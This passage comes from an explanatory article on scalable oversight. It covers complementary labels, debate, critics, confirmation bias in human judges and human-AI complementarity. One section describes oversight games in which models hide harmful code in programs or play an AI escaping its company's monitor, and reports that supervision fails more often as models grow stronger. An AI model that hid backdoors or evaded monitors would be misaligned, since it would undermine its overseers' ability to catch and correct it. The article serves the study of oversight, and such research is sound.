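times as many complementary labels. In the example this is 1 + 2/0.7, or about 3.9. With 300 ordinary labels the estimate of 70% would have a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, and with 300 complementary labels it would be 5.2. The occasional "yes" makes up for some of this. If researchers ask about 1,000 questions with four options, they can expect about 250 "yes" and 750 "no" answers, which together are worth about 444 ordinary labels.

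Yin and colleagues tried the method on two tasks whose options roughly correspond to specialist fields. In one, a language model assigned Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries. In the other, it sorted medical abstracts by type of disease. They used K − 1 complementary labels for every ordinary one. The table gives the estimated accuracy and its standard error.

| Labels used | Financial reports | Medical abstracts |
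|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 70.4% ± 1.0 |
| Complementary | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 68.8% ± 1.1 |
| Both, weighted by precision | 22.6% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

Adding complementary labels made the estimate noticeably more precise on the medical abstracts but helped little on the financial reports, even though they outnumbered ordinary labels there 15 to 1. With 16 options and a system that is right about 20% of the time, it takes about 71 complementary labels to replace one ordinary label.

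The researchers generated every "yes" and "no" in these tests from answers they already had, without involving any cardiologists or financial analysts. The results confirm that the arithmetic works, but they can't show whether real specialists are reliable enough for the method to work.

### What happens when specialists make mistakes

Suppose there are four options, and each specialist fails to recognise 15% of the cases in their own field. About 5% of the "no" answers are then wrong. If these mistakes are independent of the system's, a system that is right 70% of the time will appear to be right 61% of the time. If the specialists overlook only cases that the system also gets wrong, the estimate is 71%. Such shared errors cannot be detected from the data, and they are just as hard to detect in preferences.

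Choosing the specialist at random matters even more. If people could choose which option to rule out, the formula could give almost any result. For a system whose true accuracy is 70%, someone who always ruled out an absurd option that the system never picks would make q equal to 1 and the estimated accuracy 100%. Someone who always ruled out the most tempting wrong option might catch all of the system's errors, which would make q equal to 0.7 and the estimated accuracy 10%.

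People do choose unevenly when they can. For *CLImage* (2023), crowd workers looked at one photograph at a time and chose a label that did not fit it. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) reports that they saw four candidate labels for each photograph and had an error rate of 3.93% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They tended to choose labels from a distant category, such as a vehicle for a photograph of an animal. Assigning specialists at random, as Yin and colleagues propose, prevents this unevenness.

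As with matching, the error rate of 3.93% is low partly because chance accuracy is high. A worker who picked labels at random would be wrong only 10% of the time. With 20 classes, the workers in *CLImage* made 44% fewer errors than they would have by choosing at random, while workers who named the class in a separate study made 73% fewer than random naming would. Complementary labels are more useful when the judge can't name the right answer at all.

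### How a "no" differs from a preference

A judge who prefers one answer to another has not said whether either is wrong, so the scores of a reward model trained on preferences have no fixed zero. If a cardiologist says that a patient does not have heart disease, that judgment counts against every answer that names a heart disease, whatever the alternative was. With enough judgments of this kind we can tell, for example, that a system is right 70% of the time, while preferences could show only that it is better than some other system.

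A single "no" gives much less information about a single answer. In the example with four options, an answer that avoids the ruled-out option is right with probability 0.7/0.9, or 78%, compared with 70% before that option was ruled out. The method also needs a list of options that includes the right one. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. For example, when a large piece of software fails, the engineers responsible for each part can say whether the fault is in theirs. It is harder to see how to do this for a research plan or for advice about a dog.

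They also used complementary labels to improve question-answering systems. A program proposed many designs, and they used the labels to pick the best. On three benchmarks, the chosen designs beat handmade ones. Selecting by the corrected estimate instead of the raw share q gave a better design on the medical abstracts (67.8% against 61.6%) and a worse one on difficult science questions (42.4% against 47.2%). Yin and colleagues attribute this to the extra noise in the corrected figure. But the correction can't change which of two designs scores higher on the same labels, so chance, or the way the program reacted to the numbers it received, seems a likelier cause.

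### Splitting a task into parts

A judge who can't assess a long answer may be able to assess its parts. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI used this idea to train a system that summarises whole books. The system summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, and people gave feedback on these smaller tasks without having to read the book.

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents software that splits two chatbot answers into short claims, fades the claims that have little to do with the question, and links similar claims across the answers. People can then compare individual claims before choosing the better answer. In a test with 160 people, accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with this display than with ordinary text, and 6.4 points higher when people were unsure. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer. The researchers say the display isn't suited to judging tone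 or coherence, which depend on the whole text.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the preferences of the crowd workers in the data that Bai and colleagues collected. If those workers had been fooled by confident but false answers, a display that led people to the same choice would count as improving accuracy.

Splitting also doesn't give judges knowledge they lack. It can isolate the reassuring answer's claim that a little dark chocolate is harmless, which makes the claim easier to look up but no easier to judge from memory. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried a fully automated version on two-option questions in law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. One model split the material into separate facts, a program checked each fact with web searches, and the model combined the results into a verdict. This was no more accurate than asking a model the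 question directly.

### How critiques and debate work

The simplest way to give a judge more information is to add a critic. One model answers the question, and a second says whether it agrees with the answer and why. The judge uses both to decide whether the answer is right. A critic of the reassuring chocolate answer might object that it doesn't account for the dog's weight, and quote the dose at which chocolate becomes toxic. The judge could then check that figure even if they hadn't known it mattered.

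In a debate, two models defend opposite answers. They usually speak in rounds, and each can respond to the other's earlier arguments. The judge reads the transcript and picks a side. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than the judge. They hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. If so, a judge could follow the dispute down to a point small enough to check.

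Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and no one argues against it. When two copies of the same model debate, their persuasiveness should roughly cancel out, unless the truth is harder to argue for.

In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, critics helped some model judges reject wrong answers. The judges labelled one proposed answer at a time as right or wrong, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In the baseline, the model that wrote the answer argued for it without a reply. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

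| Task | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |

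The third gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, because the baseline improved. The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the critic's objections. In the three successful pairs, the judge had worked through the problem for itself at least 91% of the time in full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so 31% of the time in debates, compared with 82% when it was given only the arguments of the model defending its own answer. The study covered only five pairs of models, so it is still a hypothesis that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks the critic's objections.

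Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they also read the later rounds. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second model that argued for its own answer didn't produce the same gain. One independent critique may therefore be enough for a judge who labels finished answers. This experiment didn't address whether longer debates are better for training a system.

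### Debate with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people as well as models. Their five human experiments had 507 participants in total. The judges chose between two opposing statements about a scientific or technological development that few people know well, such as mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

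Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is encouraging, but the debate group started with lower accuracy. A group that starts below 50% can improve just by becoming unsure and guessing, which would account for up to 8.7 of the 16.3 points gained. The consultancy group started above 50%, so it could not improve this way. After reading the debate, people still chose the false statement 42.4% of the time.

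Combining the weighted votes of several people who judged the same debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Using groups of models did not reliably raise accuracy, however many judges there were. In groups of copies of one model, judges who started with the right answer abandoned it more often than judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it. Discussion among judges with the same weaknesses can apparently spread errors.

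Single model judges had mixed results too. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. These judges knew most of the answers beforehand, so their results provide little evidence about judges who don't. Carro and colleagues also note that in earlier experiments debate worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Some of debate's success may therefore come from debaters finding and quoting evidence, which is useful but different from helping a judge reason about evidence the judge can already see.

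The format that suits one judge may not suit another. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares ordinary debate with a cooperative format, where two models try to settle their disagreement step by step and present the result to a model judge. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative format, but the two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak judge may find it easier to follow an agreed line of reasoning than to judge a clever argument. But if the two models share a misconception, they will agree on it, and the judge will lose its only sign that something was in dispute.

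### As the supervised system grows stronger

All these experiments use a particular judge and a particular system, but systems keep improving. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how a supervisor's chances change as the gap in ability widens. They had language models of many different strengths play four games, with one side as the supervisor:

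- In Debate, a model judge reads three rounds between two models on opposite sides of a question and picks a side, without seeing the source text.
- In Mafia, five players try to find out which player in the game is secretly working against them.
- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a harmful function in a program, and the supervisor inspects that one program.
- In Wargames, a model plays an AI that is trying to escape from a company, and the supervisor plays its monitor.

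The researchers measured general ability by each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. A gap of 400 points means people should prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The researchers fitted lines to the results of each game and used them to predict how often supervision would succeed at that gap. The predictions were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. In general, supervision succeeds less often as the supervised system grows stronger.

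A judge who tossed a coin would pick the right side of a debate half the time, so debate's 51.7% closes only about 3% of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy. The other games have far lower scores, but a player who acted at random would almost never win them.

These predictions already take into account supervision in several steps, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one. Smaller gaps are easier to manage, but every step has to succeed, and three steps that each work 90% of the time will all work only 73% of the time. When the game strongly favours the supervised system, a single step is best.

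The most hopeful finding of Engels and colleagues is that more capable judges generally judged debates better, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading them. Recchia and colleagues caution that the questions didn't get harder as the models got stronger. More capable judges may simply have known more of the answers, in which case the improvement wouldn't carry over to questions that no judge can answer.

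### Judges who know what the system thinks

In a well-designed debate, the judge doesn't know which side the system would take if asked directly. Outside the laboratory, the judge has often already seen the system's answer and has reason to trust it. People then tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe (*confirmation bias*).

Recchia and colleagues studied this in two experiments with human judges, using the questions about law, medicine and Lojban. In both, the judges chose between two possible answers to each question. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

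In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each and could chat with the model about them. They were right 55% of the time beforehand and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a short debate. That half was right 73% of the time and the other half 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the model was wrong, those who had read both arguments were clearly more likely to get the answer right.

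The second experiment gave people far more time. Each of 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw the model's answer and reasoning, and half also saw its suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. Ten other people, who researched the questions without seeing any model's answer, also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers. Experts thought only about 40% of the model's suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

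People became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This was true even of a group who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people counted support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. The reassuring chocolate answer might mention, correctly, that white chocolate contains very little of the substance that harms dogs. An owner who confirms this may then trust the false conclusion about dark chocolate more.

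Always accepting the model's answer would have given 75% accuracy, slightly more than any of the assisted groups achieved. But a judge who did that would approve all of the model's mistakes, and the model could learn nothing from the feedback. For training, how often a judge catches errors matters more than how often the judge is right overall.

The same distinction affects an earlier, more optimistic result from Bowman and colleagues, who found that people who chatted with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the success may have come from people answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy works only while people know things that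 the model doesn't.

### Combining human and AI judgements

People and models often make different mistakes, so combining their judgements could work better than using either alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the potential gain. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including questions about facts, possible lies by AI systems, and plans that might be unsafe. People judged one item at a time, and the most common answer among three people counted as the human answer.

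Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the items, while the model was right and people wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would therefore be right on 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0% of the items.

It is hard to know which of the two sources to trust. When exactly one of them is right, it is the model 55% of the time, so a method for choosing between them has to do better than that to be useful. The researchers tried many methods, mostly based on how confident each side was. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and type of help, even the method that did best on the test items was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the better source. Sonnet's stated confidence was a fairly weak guide. Given one right and one wrong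 answer, it was higher for the right one 73% of the time.

Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of helping people before they answered. In the first, people saw up to three answers suggested by Sonnet, in random order and with reasons, and chose one or gave their own. In the second, a Gemini model split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second, but people became much worse at catching the model's errors. On items that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with its suggestions. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when the task was split up.

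Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On the questions about lying, when Sonnet's preferred suggestion was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which one the model preferred. Splitting the task often left people with little to do. On questions about different cultures, the model had filled in 96% of the parts. People also recognised fewer unsafe plans with either kind of help (81.2% and 84.9%) than without it (89.7%). The comparison was not designed to prove cause and effect, so some of these differences may have other explanations, but the decline in caught errors was similar with both methods.

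This suggests two remedies, which Shi and colleagues have not yet tested on these tasks. One is to record the person's own judgement before showing any advice. The other is to show evidence without a verdict, which led people to rely on AI more appropriately in an earlier study of fact-checking. For example, an owner whose dog has eaten chocolate would see a table of toxic doses by body weight before seeing the two chatbot answers.
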